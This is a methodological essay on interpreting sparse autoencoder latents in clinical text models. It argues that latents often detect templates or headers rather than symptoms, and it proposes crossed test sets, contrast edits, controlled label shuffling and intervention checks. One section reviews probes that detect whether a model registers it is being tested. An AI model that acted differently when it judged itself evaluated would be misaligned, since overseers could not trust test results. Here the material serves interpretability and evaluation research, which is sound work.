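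### How a stock phrase becomes a diagnosis

CAST also produces an audit trail for each prediction, listing the latents that contributed most, with their names and diagnosis codes. The contribution of latent $j$ is

$$A_j = \sum_t f_j(h_t)\,\big(\nabla_t s \cdot W^{dec}_j\big)$$

where $s$ is the model's raw score for death and $\nabla_t s$ is the direction in which a change to token $t$'s activation would raise that score fastest. The formula estimates how much the score would fall if the latent were removed. Mu and Chen compared it with actual removal on 30 notes and found an average rank correlation of 0.976, so the ranking of latents by influence is fairly dependable on this evidence. But the check has no bearing on the names, and several of these don't match the published examples. All four latents below come from the TopK SAE for ClinicalBERT at layer 11.

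| Latent | Name or description | Example context | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6730 | COPD exacerbation | temp > 101.5, worsening pain, drainage | +0.15 |
| 4415 | "Soft" abdomen with normal bowel sounds | abd: soft, nt, nd, normal | +0.21 |
| 1645 | Presence or absence of major procedures | major surgical or invasive procedure: | −0.12 |
| 6567 | Independent ambulation | activity status: ambulatory - independent | −0.19 |

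In the main text, latent 6730 appears as "COPD exacerbation", a sudden worsening of chronic lung disease. In the appendix, the same latent is described as "worsening of existing symptoms or emergence of new symptoms", and its example mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, but nothing about the lungs. This reads like the standard advice on when to call a doctor after an operation.

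The codes suggest how latent 6730 got its name. It has two, for exacerbations of COPD and of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The diseases have little in common except the word "exacerbation" in their official titles. Gemini probably described the latent as "worsening", supplied "exacerbation" as a search term, and then had to choose from the diagnoses the search returned. This is an inference from the published codes, description and prompt, and Mu and Chen don't discuss it. They publish only one of the latent's ten contexts, so the other nine might fit the name better.

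The prompt makes such errors likely. It requires five formal medical search terms for every latent, and if the latent detects formatting, Gemini must use "the most relevant medical context visible in the examples." A detector of the "Chief complaint" header would therefore get search terms from the complaints that follow the header, and then perhaps a code for one of them. Gemini can choose only codes that the search has found, so it can't invent codes, but it can still assign a real code to a latent it doesn't fit. Latent 4415, for instance, has a code for abnormal bowel sounds although it is described as detecting normal ones. Latent 6567 responds to patients who walk unaided but has codes for abnormal gait and immobility.

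Latent 1645 is the closest match to the invented header detector. Its example context is the section header "major surgical or invasive procedure" followed by a colon. One example is not enough to tell whether the latent also responds to the text after the header. If it responds only to the header, its description is wrong, and CAST has kept a formatting latent because of its clinical name.

The suppression rule protects such latents because it keeps any latent that even one run labels mortality-related. For this SAE, Gemini gave 79% of the latents that label, perhaps because the prompt begins with the statement that the model predicts death. A label this common doesn't filter out much. All three runs gave the same answer about artifacts for 88% to 93% of latents, depending on the SAE, but they used the same language model, prompt and examples, so they could easily agree on the same mistake.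 The published prompt also has no instruction to assign a category, which the suppression rule requires, so the prompt may be incomplete.

The latents chosen for the main text make the audit look more convincing than the longer list in the appendix does. Mu and Chen describe the latents that raise the predicted risk as clinically plausible, and list four, with contributions from +0.18 for palliative care down to +0.02 for acute kidney failure. The appendix list starts with a latent for a soft abdomen, at +0.21. A soft abdomen is a normal finding, and the latent may simply detect the shorthand of a physical examination. Another latent in the appendix responds to improvement in the patient's condition, yet also raises the predicted risk, by 0.09. The main text omits both. The two lists also differ on latent 7211, a mobility latent, which belongs to the TopK SAE with −0.20 in one and to the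 BatchTopK SAE with −0.26 in the other.

### Documentation habits worth keeping

The latents that most lowered the predicted risk respond to mobility. The example context for three of them is the line "activity status: ambulatory - independent". This looks like a fixed field in the discharge form, with wording that staff select rather than write. But it also records that the patient can walk without help, which is a good reason to expect survival. Removing every latent tied to template wording would therefore remove one of the model's most sensible predictors.

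If these latents represent mobility, they should not activate when the same field says that the patient is bedbound. If they do activate, they are responding to the presence of the field, whatever the answer. The field's presence might still predict survival if staff fill it in less often for very sick patients. The latents would then be useful predictors at this hospital, but "independent ambulation" would be the wrong name for them.

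CAST may have removed some answers of this kind. One suppressed latent responds to boxes marked "yes" or "no", and its example is a question about whether staff had considered certain services. The brackets are formatting, but the mark inside them records a decision about the patient. If the latent distinguishes a ticked "yes" from a ticked "no", subtracting it discards that decision. Mu and Chen warn that artifact and workflow features may carry valid clinical information, or information correlated with demographic groups. They recommend that experts review the suppressed latents and test subgroups of patients separately before any clinical use.

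A format cue that depends on the patient's condition, like the palliative care form, can stay in a risk model as long as staff keep recording it in the same way. It should also be available when the prediction is made, which rules out a field that records the outcome. Even then, the audit trail should list it as a form or field, not as a diagnosis.

### Templates in generated radiology reports

The model in CAST only reads templates, but some radiology models write them, so a latent that produces standard phrases may be working as it should. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that write reports from chest X-rays, using SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on the models' activations. Its most detailed results are for RadVLM.

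They selected about 500 latents per layer whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then set each latent to zero while RadVLM wrote reports for 100 X-rays, and measured the change in the number of errors. They classed a latent as one to boost if zeroing it increased errors, and as one to suppress if zeroing it decreased them. The four latents below are from layer 16. The last column gives the number of reports, out of 9,951, in which the latent was active.

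| Latent | Typical text | Change per report without it | Label | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5872 | The lungs are clear. The cardiomediastinal silhouette is within normal… | 0.28 more false findings | Anatomic checklist | 9,951 |
| 16965 | There is no evidence of pneumothorax. | 0.27 more false findings | Explicit negation | 290 |
| 4240 | No pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. No pneumonia. | 0.09 fewer wrong locations | Negation-chain template | 825 |
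| 29962 | There is no pneumothorax or pleural effusion. | 0.11 fewer wrong severities | Generic-normal template | 390 |

All four latents respond to stock phrases about normal findings, but their labels differ widely. Latents 16965 and 4240 both fire on statements that something is absent. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call this a habit of careful radiology writing for the latent that reduces errors, and a "template trap" for the one that increases them. They call latent 5872 a generic normal-report template in their discussion and a good reporting habit in the appendix. They observe that the labels divide cleanly between good habits and traps, but this is less impressive if whoever wrote the labels already knew each latent's effect. Someone who saw only the published snippets would be unlikely to divide the latents the same way.

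The paper defines each latent by its effect on errors and offers these labels only as hypotheses, based on the latent's three strongest examples. Readers can also use the counts to correct some of the paper's claims. For example, it says that latents 5872 and 16965 are active in nearly all reports, but latent 16965 passed the activity threshold in only 3% of them.

The best evidence that latent 4240 tracks a template is its position. 98% of its firing occurs in the second half of a report, typically about nine tenths of the way through, where RadVLM lists the conditions it has not found. But position alone doesn't show whether the latent tracks the list format or the absence of conditions, because statements about absent conditions tend to come at the end. One test would be to make the model state the same absences in a full sentence at the start of a report and see whether the latent still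 fires.

The effects on errors also need caution. A change of 0.09 errors per report is nine errors in 100 reports, and the listed latents had some of the largest effects among roughly 500 candidates and four types of error. With that many comparisons, some effects would look large by chance.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then boosted and suppressed the selected latents together. On 3,314 test reports, RadVLM missed 654 fewer findings but reported 1,112 more false ones. They attribute much of this change to more complete reports with some templated repetition. If they are right, the template latents affect the report's claims about the patient as well as its layout. The overall quality score rose slightly, and it also rose on X-rays from Indiana University without retraining. CAST has not yet been tested at another institution.

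### An earlier dictionary for medical codes

Latents that mix clinical terms with header words had already appeared in *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), which studied a model that assigns billing codes to MIMIC-III discharge notes. A standard way to explain such a model is to highlight the words that influenced each code, but this often highlights words like "and". Wu and colleagues trained SAEs with 6,144 latents to find out what the model had stored at these words.

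One example is a latent for wounds that fail to heal. It is most active on "dehiscence", the reopening of a surgical wound, with a value of 0.277, but it is almost as active on "first" (0.275), "sex" (0.274), "service" (0.274) and "name" (0.272). "Sex" and "service" are fields at the top of a MIMIC-III discharge note, and "first name" is part of a de-identification tag. A latent for depression has a value of 0.439 on "depression" and 0.409 on "social", where the header "social history" follows a list of past illnesses that ends in depression.

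Wu and colleagues' explanation for such words is that, in this kind of model, each token's activation can include information from the text around it, so the word "and" in a note about an infected wound can carry the concept of poor healing. If so, the wound latent responds to the right concept on an unexpected word. The latent could equally be a blend of the concept and the header of the notes in which it occurs. *Sparse but Wrong* found this kind of blending when SAEs had too few active latents.

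The paper's main test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It took common words that the highlighting method had linked to a code and checked whether each word's strongest latents pointed back to that code. They did for 91% of the words, compared with 37% for a random set of directions. But a latent that blended a header with a diagnosis would also pass this test.

Results were weaker in a smaller test with human readers. A doctor and a medical trainee saw four contexts in which a latent was highly active and one unrelated context, and had to pick out the unrelated one. They chose correctly for 49% of latents from the same type of SAE and 44% of random directions, compared with 20% expected from guessing. So for many of these latents, the readers could see no clear theme.

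The examples with header words come from an early version of the SAEs, which Wu and colleagues replaced because they considered it poorly trained, so the examples are weak evidence about the later version. For any SAE, it would be simple to test whether the latent detects the header fields, because every note in the collection has the same fields at the top and most of the patients have no wound problem. If the latent also reaches 0.274 on "sex" and "service" in those patients' notes, it detects the fields. If it stays at zero there, Wu and colleagues' explanation is probably right.

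## Which test texts separate format from symptom content?

One test of the wound latent would use notes that have the header fields but describe no wound. A crossed design goes further by including every format both with and without the target concept, so the test set has the combinations that the original collection lacked.

### Four averages instead of two

Suppose the team behind the "depressed mood" latent collects all four kinds of note and finds these mean activations:

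| | Symptom | No symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Plain text | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The usual comparison sets depressed patients' notes in the template against other notes in plain text, and gives a difference of 4.2 − 0.3 = 3.9. With all four means, the team can split this difference in two. Write $m$ for a mean, with T or P for template or plain text and S or N for symptom or no symptom:

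$$\text{format effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{TS}-m_{PS}) + (m_{TN}-m_{PN})\right] = 3.6$$

$$\text{content effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{TS}-m_{TN}) + (m_{PS}-m_{PN})\right] = 0.3$$

The two effects always add up to the difference measured in the usual comparison, so here the template accounts for 92% of the difference used to name the latent.

The symptom adds 0.3 in both formats. When it adds different amounts, there is an interaction:

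$$\text{interaction} = (m_{TS}-m_{TN}) - (m_{PS}-m_{PN})$$

Another latent has means of 4.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in the same order. The usual comparison again gives 3.9, but the format effect is 2.0, the content effect 1.9 and the interaction 3.6. The symptom adds 3.7 in the template but only 0.1 in plain text, so neither effect describes this latent well. It detects depression only in notes that use the template, so the team should report the content effect separately for each format.

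An interaction can also come from the SAE's ReLU. If the template and the symptom each add 3 to a latent's input and the bias is −2.5, the latent is 3.5 when both are present, 0.5 when one is, and 0 when neither is. The interaction is 2.5, although the two contributions add up before the ReLU. Computing the effects on the values before the ReLU shows whether this has happened.

### AUC within one format

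A content effect of 0.3 can be useful even when the format effect is 3.6, if activations vary little among texts with the same format and label. If activations in each such group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.3 separates positive from negative texts within each format with an AUC of 0.98. With a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is 0.58. The within-format AUC measures this separation by comparing positive texts only with negative texts in the same format. The pure template detector gives both texts in every such pair the same score, so its AUC falls from 0.85 when formats are pooled to 0.5 within each format.

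A pooled AUC can also understate how well a latent separates depressed patients' notes from other patients' notes within each format. If scores hardly varied around the four means above, the within-format AUC would be 1.0, but the pooled AUC in a balanced crossed set would be only 0.75, because depressed patients' notes in plain text score lower than other patients' notes in the template. Anyone who plans to use one threshold for all formats needs both AUCs.

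The within-format AUC is often imprecise, because a confounded collection has few texts in the unusual combinations. Near chance, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}$$

for $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative texts. The 800 positive and 100 negative notes with the template give an error of 0.03. A collection a tenth as large would have 80 and 10, with an error of 0.10, so even an AUC of 0.65 would be compatible with chance. If every positive note has the template and no negative one does, there are no pairs to compare and the team has to find or write the missing texts.

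### A crossed test of evaluation awareness

Devbunova's study of probes for evaluation awareness (whether a model registers that it is being tested) crosses format with the purpose of the prompt instead of with symptom content. Devbunova took test questions from three standard benchmarks, ordinary requests from the chat collection ShareGPT, and conversational tests from the dialogue benchmark MuTual, and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the chat requests in test layout.

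Putting her percentages into the formulas above gives these effects, in percentage points:

| Groups used to train the probe | Format effect | Effect of purpose | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chat | 97 | 2 | 4 |
| All four groups | 3 | 96 | −9 |

She rewrote only the requests that suited a benchmark template, which may already have resembled exam questions. That resemblance can't explain the result in the first row, because the probe had classified none of the original chat requests as tests.

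The second row is harder to interpret. The chat requests had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions, so Devbunova selected chat requests so that the two groups had similar lengths, with 1,076 prompts in each. She didn't match the other two groups, and the MuTual lines stayed shorter. A probe trained on all four groups could therefore use length, as well as source, to tell the conversational tests from ordinary chat.

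The format effect may also depend on model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons that models with under 5 billion parameters gave for calling a prompt a test. The share was about 60% for models near 12 billion parameters. However, models' stated reasons may not be their real ones.

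### The same case in other layouts

The quickest test is a blank template. If the "depressed mood" latent fires on an empty form as strongly as on one filled in for a depressed patient, the layout or the headings are enough to activate it. The result is less informative if the latent doesn't fire, because empty forms are rare in hospital records and a latent that responds to "Chief complaint" followed by any complaint at all wouldn't fire on one. A heading like "Mood" can also make the test misleading, because it might activate a genuine latent for the topic of mood. Filling in the form for a patient with a sprained ankle solves the first problem, and using neutral headings like "Section 1" solves the second.

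Another test presents one case as a form, a bulleted list, a letter and a single paragraph. A latent that keeps its value across all four doesn't depend on those layouts, though it might depend on others. But a latent with the same value on every text would also pass, and so would one that responds to any mention of a patient. Each layout therefore needs a second version without the symptom, which makes the test a crossed design with four formats. A layout change can't affect the activations on earlier words, so it should come before the symptom. In the prompts that Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared, the multiple-choice instructions came after the patient's story, so they couldn't change the activations on it.

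The blank form and the varied layouts test different parts of a claim. Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature: it fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, it doesn't fire on other text that contains phrases common in reasoning, and its value doesn't change when the reasoning is reworded. A contrastive search checks only the first condition. The blank form corresponds to the second and the varied layouts to the third.

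A latent's name determines which changes to a text it should stay active through. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the point that a latent named for a grammatical contrast should stay active when the vocabulary changes, but one named for a particular word need not. Similarly, if the header is removed from a document, a latent named "Chief complaint header" should stop activating, but one named "depressed mood" should not.

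### Small edits to the symptom

Instead of changing the layout around the symptom, the team can leave the layout alone and edit the symptom. This approach comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They had experts make small changes to existing test items, usually changes that altered the correct answer. Because the edits were small, any accidental clues in the original item remained in the edited one, where they now pointed to the wrong answer. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets every item in it right:

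$$\text{consistent on } C(x) \iff \hat{y}' = y' \ \text{ for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

A test set can pair each note about a depressed patient with the same note without the symptom. The template detector has the same value on both, so it classifies one note in each pair correctly. Its accuracy is 50%, but its consistency, the share of pairs in which it classifies both notes correctly, is zero.

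Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original test items. A set of about 1,000 items took roughly one person-week to make. They recommend writing the edits without trying them on a model, because otherwise the edits come to reflect that model's weaknesses. They also caution that failing a contrast set shows that a model doesn't follow the correct rule, but passing one can't confirm that it does.

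For depressed mood, adding "She has felt low and hopeless on most days" to the ankle note tests whether the symptom is enough to activate the latent in a text otherwise unrelated to depression. Replacing that sentence in a depressed patient's note with a neutral one of similar length tests whether the latent still activates without it. Simply deleting the sentence would also shorten the note.

The third edit negates the symptom but keeps its vocabulary. If a latent fires equally on "reports low mood" and "denies low mood", it tracks the mention of low mood, not its presence. The model may still represent the denial separately. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes an SAE for medical text with a separate latent for negation or lack of association. If "denies low mood" activates one latent for low mood and another for negation, the only mistake would be naming the first one "patient is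 depressed".

Word order also matters, because in a field that reads "Low mood: no", the answer comes after "low mood" and cannot change the activations on those words. With max pooling, a latent that fires on them may get the same score whether the answer is yes or no.

### Edits that barely move the latents

Sometimes an edit changes the meaning a great deal and the latents hardly at all. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the example of "the patient received 3 doses" and "the patient received 8 doses". He trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on three small language models and measured how far the latents moved between two such sentences, relative to their size:

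$$D = \frac{\|z' - z\|}{\|z\|}$$

$z$ and $z'$ are the lists of all latent values at the last token of the two sentences. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator. In Gemma 2, $D$ averaged 0.073 across 50 pairs with a swapped number, and 0.035 across the 20% of those pairs with the weakest response.

$D$ combines all 4,096 latents, so a small value could hide one latent that changes a lot. The SAE's latents also still contain information about the dose, since a probe could read it from them about as well as the test allowed. Balogh explains that the digit appears in the text, and he is more worried about distinctions that no single word carries.

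Negation is one of these. In Qwen 2.5, a probe on the model's activations could tell negated sentences from the originals perfectly (AUC 1.00), but a probe on a standard SAE's latents reached only 0.85. When Balogh added a penalty for responding unevenly to different edits, the SAE's AUC rose to 0.91. So if a latent fails a negation test, the SAE may have lost a distinction that the model makes. Training a probe on the model's activations for the same pairs would show whether it had.

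Even edits that preserve a text's meaning change some latents. Balogh therefore also compared edits that change the meaning with edits that preserve it, and tested how well the two kinds could be distinguished by how far the latents moved. The "depressed mood" team could do the same by replacing "on most days" with "nearly every day". If this changes the latent as much as removing the symptom does, the response to the removal is not evidence that the latent tracks low mood.

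### Matched negatives and new sources

When editing isn't practical, the team can look for real negative notes that resemble the positive ones. For example, they could pair a depressed patient's note with one of similar length from the same clinic, about a patient who has panic attacks but no low mood. If a latent distinguishes the two notes, the clinic, the length and the general topic of mental health can't explain the difference.

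Matching controls only for the properties the team matched on. Two notes of equal length can still differ in their number of headers. Some positive notes may also have no match. If the clinic uses its template for every depressed patient and nobody else, the team can't match on the template. Matching can also remove real differences. If sicker patients get longer notes, matching on length compares the longer notes of healthy patients with the shorter notes of depressed patients, who may be only mildly ill.

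Training a probe (or choosing a latent) at one hospital and testing it at another exposes cues that exist only at the first, but misses any habits the two hospitals share. The template detector would keep its AUC of 0.85 at any hospital that used the template for 80% of positive and 10% of negative notes. The same problem limits the earlier evidence on evaluation awareness. Other researchers had found that their probes also worked on benchmarks they hadn't used in training, but Devbunova points out that such datasets rarely separate being a test from looking like one.

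A lower AUC at the second hospital is also ambiguous, because the patients and diagnostic practice may differ as well as the forms. Before running the test, it helps to count how often each format occurs with each label at each hospital, because the test can reveal little about format if the counts are similar at the two hospitals.

### Shuffling the labels

Another control keeps the texts and changes the labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used the simplest version, which shuffles all the labels at random, retrains the probe on them, and averages the results over ten repetitions. Selectivity is the gap between the probe's score on the real labels and its score on the shuffled ones.

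A plain shuffle breaks every link to the label, including the one between template and label, so it can't detect a format confound. Shuffling the labels separately among the notes with the template and among those without it keeps that link. A probe that can detect only the template would get these AUCs on new notes:

| Labels | AUC | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.85 | |
| All shuffled together | 0.50 | 0.35 |
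| Shuffled within each format | 0.85 | 0 |

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of control to a different confound. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning help the model when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The study therefore retrained the probes with labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main results scored higher with the real labels, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

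Shuffling within format does not rule out a probe that uses length or topic to tell positive notes from negative ones within the template. It also changes nothing if all the notes with the template have the same label.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity to test whether probes find grammar in a model's activations or just memorise words. Selectivity is the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on a control task. In the control, each word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slightly better result on the real task is much weaker evidence about what the activations contain.

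That control measures how much a probe can memorise, not whether the labels are confounded. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. That claim is too strong for a confounded collection, since the template probe in the table has a selectivity of 0.35 under a plain shuffle. Control tasks can also mislead in the other direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompting method scored 74.48% on such a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels.

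### How many texts, and how independent

The content effect of 0.3 may take many texts to detect. For a difference $\delta$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group and a correlation $\rho$ between the two versions of a case, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1.5 and the texts with and without the symptom are about different patients ($\rho = 0$), the team needs about 390 texts in each group. If each case is written both with and without the symptom, and the values for the two versions correlate at 0.9, about 40 cases are enough.

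This gain requires an analysis that uses the pairs. Ma and colleagues compared the same texts with and without inserted tokens, but they used a test meant for independent groups. Such a test is usually less sensitive with paired data, so if it affected their results, it probably made them miss some latents that respond to inserted tokens.

Texts made from the same note or template are not independent. If the team makes $k$ edits of each note, and the results for edits of one note correlate at $r$, the effective number of independent results is roughly the total divided by $1 + (k-1)r$. For example, 200 results from ten edits of each of 20 notes, with a correlation of 0.5, give about as much information as 36 independent results. The usual remedy is to compute a clustered interval by resampling whole notes, with all their edits, instead of single texts.

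Of the 600 sentence pairs in Balogh's study, 250 shared a sentence template with at least one other pair, so he resampled templates instead of pairs. The pairs also belonged to 16 kinds of edit, such as negation or a change of drug name. For Gemma 2, his new training method improved the separation of meaningful from harmless edits by 0.037 AUC. The 95% interval ran from 0.013 to 0.063 when he kept the 16 kinds fixed, but from −0.014 to 0.087 when he resampled the kinds as well. The improvement is therefore fairly well supported for these kinds of edit, but not for others.

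The same applies to layouts. A team that tests one clinic's template with 1,000 patients learns a lot about that template but very little about templates in general. Testing a few patients in each of 30 templates would better support a general claim.

### When a language model rewrites the texts

Researchers often use a language model to produce several versions of hundreds of notes, because doing it by hand is slow. For mechanical changes, such as deleting a header or turning sentences into bullets, a short script is safer because it doesn't change the wording. A language model can remove layout that a script would miss, but it also writes in its own style, so the register changes along with the format, as in Zhu and colleagues' symptom descriptions. It sometimes changes the facts too.

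Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, describe how changing a note's style can also change its content. They wanted classifiers that ignore which doctor or nurse wrote a note. One way to get them is counterfactual augmentation, which adds versions of each note in other caregivers' styles to the training data. But if one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a model that imitates this caregiver may add invented blood pressure readings to other patients' notes, as if they were part of the style. Feder and colleagues therefore also use each patient's medications, lab results and vital signs, so that the model learns a caregiver's style from similar patients.

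Researchers trained classifiers on MIMIC-III notes to identify clinical conditions, then tested them on a dataset they treated as coming from other hospitals, labeled under the same guidelines. Precision rose by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 compared with training on the original notes alone. Simply asking a language model for more examples helped less than any other method they tried. On restaurant reviews with an artificial confound, this approach lowered accuracy from 0.64 to 0.62, while the researchers' own method raised it to 0.75.

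The main clinical experiment changed the vectors that represent the notes, not their wording, so its result doesn't show that rewritten notes are reliable. It started with the vector for a patient's earlier note and added the average change seen in similar patients whose later note came from a different caregiver. The restaurant experiment did use rewritten text.

Rewriting a text can also add content that hides a format effect. When DeepSeek-V3 turned chat requests into multiple-choice questions for Devbunova, it sometimes filled in an answer. Her probe classified 55–70% of the rewritten requests as tests when these answers were included, and 94–95% after she removed them. The probe read only the last token, so text added at the end could easily affect it.

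Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to cancel out the rewriter's style. They studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models, but the method also works for latents. Instead of comparing a rewritten text with the original, they rewrite it a second time to reverse the change and compare the two rewrites. For a note $x$ without the symptom and a latent $f$, the estimated effect of the symptom is

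$$\delta = f(\text{Re}(x, 1)) - f(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x, 1), 0))$$

where $\text{Re}(x, 1)$ adds the symptom and $\text{Re}(x, 0)$ takes it out. Suppose the symptom raises the latent by 0.3 and the rewriter's tidy style raises it by 0.8. A plain note at 0.3 goes up to 1.4 after the first rewrite, so comparing it with the original gives an effect of 1.1. The second rewrite brings it down to 1.1, and the difference between the two rewrites is the correct 0.3.

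Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect. Clinical notes could easily violate the first assumption. If the rewriter adds a "Risk assessment" header whenever it rewrites a note to make the patient depressed, and deletes the header when it reverses the change, the header's effect stays in the estimate. SAE latents can violate the second assumption because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

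The double rewrite is also a check on the rewriter. If the rewriter changed only the intended attribute, reversing the change should restore the original distribution of scores. In a test on sentiment, the scores did not return to their original distribution, which showed that the rewriter had changed other things too.

Feder and colleagues also suggest comparing notes rewritten in one caregiver's style with real notes that this caregiver wrote about similar patients. If enough real notes exist, a statistical test comparing the two sets can reveal an artificial style. Neither check will reliably catch a single wrong fact. To catch those errors, a reader has to compare the symptoms, negations, drugs and numbers listed from each pair of texts. This reader should preferably be a clinician who doesn't know which version is the original. The team should also count headers, bullets and words in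 the finished texts, because a rewriter that makes the depressed patients' notes longer creates a new format confound.

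## Does intervening on a feature show what it represents?

A crossed test set shows which texts make a latent fire, but not whether the language model uses the latent. Researchers test that by changing the latent's value and observing the output. A change in the output doesn't confirm the latent's name, because intervening on a latent that detects headers can also change the model's diagnosis.

### Ablating and steering the header detector

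Suppose the "depressed mood" team ends each note with the question "Is this patient depressed?" and records the probability that the model answers "yes". The team can then ablate the latent by subtracting its contribution at every token, as CAST does, or steer with it by adding a fixed multiple of its direction.

On depressed patients' notes with the "Chief complaint" header, ablation lowers the probability of "yes" from 80% to 60%. This is good evidence that the latent affects the diagnosis. But the latent detects the header, so the result means the model treats the header as a sign of depression, which is reasonable if most notes with the header come from a psychiatric clinic. Steering is just as ambiguous. Adding the latent's direction to a plain note about a sprained ankle may make "yes" more likely because the model now treats the note as a psychiatric one.

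Ablating a latent also has no effect where the latent is already zero. In a confounded collection, ablating the header detector therefore changes the answers only for depressed patients, just as ablating a symptom latent would.

### Measuring the diagnosis and the layout separately

The team can learn more by recording a second output, such as the probability that the next line of the note is another section header, and by testing depressed patients' notes both in the template and in plain text. The table gives hypothetical changes in log-odds after ablation, where the drop from 80% to 60% is a change of about −1.

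| Latent | Diagnosis, template | Diagnosis, plain text | Next header, template | Next header, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header detector that the model ignores in diagnosis | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Header detector that the model uses in diagnosis | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Symptom latent | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blend of header and symptom | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |

The first column shows the results of an ablation test that uses only the original notes and question. Three of the four latents look the same in that column.

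The blended latent in the last row points halfway between the header's direction and the symptom's. In this row, we assume that the outputs change in proportion to the activations. In the template, ablating the latent removes both the header and the symptom, and no strength of ablation would remove the header alone. In plain text, the latent fires half as strongly, so ablating it removes half of the symptom's effect. The ablation also pushes the activation away from the header's direction, although the note has no header.

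The header detector doesn't fire in plain text, so its zeros there add little to the crossed test. The team can fill this gap by steering, adding each latent's direction as the model processes the plain ankle note. The header detector's direction should make another header more likely, and the symptom latent's direction should make only the diagnosis more likely.

Even this result wouldn't show that the latent's name is correct. A latent for antidepressants or for psychiatry in general might also make the diagnosis more likely without affecting the layout, so the team should ask about other conditions too. A latent that does represent symptoms might also make a "Risk assessment" header more likely, because clinicians write that section for depressed patients. Headers with no link to mood, such as "Section 2", are a safer measure of layout.

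If ablation changes nothing, the model may not use the latent, or it may get the same information elsewhere. Suppose the model treats a note as psychiatric if it contains either "Chief complaint" or "Mental status examination", and each header has its own latent. For a note with both headers, ablating either latent alone leaves the probability of "yes" at 80%, and the probability falls only when the team ablates both. A latent that does represent symptoms can seem useless for the same reason, if a second latent responds to the word "hopeless" in the same notes.

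### Do activations predict the effect of an intervention?

Most searches rank latents by how their activations differ between groups of texts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tests how well such rankings predict the effects of interventions. The quantity it tries to predict is called the intervention attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

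$H$ contains the activations for a prompt, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the intervention makes to them, and $F(H)$ is the log-probability of the answer. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ measures how quickly that log-probability changes with each activation. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. CAST's audit trail uses a similar estimate.

The paper compares this with a prediction that uses no gradients. A linear probe relates the answer's log-probability to the latent's score across many prompts, and its slope predicts how much an intervention will change that log-probability.

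A small example from the paper shows how a probe and an intervention can disagree. An activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first number has a slope of 1, which implies that raising this number by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it alone doesn't change the output. The confounded collection has the same structure if the first number stands for the header and the second for the symptom.

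The paper also proves, more generally, that two models can give the same output for every observed activation and still respond differently to an edit in a direction along which those activations never vary. So no statistic of the observed activations and outputs can, in general, determine the effect of such an edit, however many latents or texts the researcher compares.

The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting numbers. The researchers selected latents on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others, comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and length.

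| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

Each score is the share of single-latent ablations, among those with a nonzero effect, for which the method correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely. The probe's scores are below chance (50%) partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero for any latent that fires only earlier in the prompt. This includes latents that fire only on headers, since headers usually come well before the end of a note.

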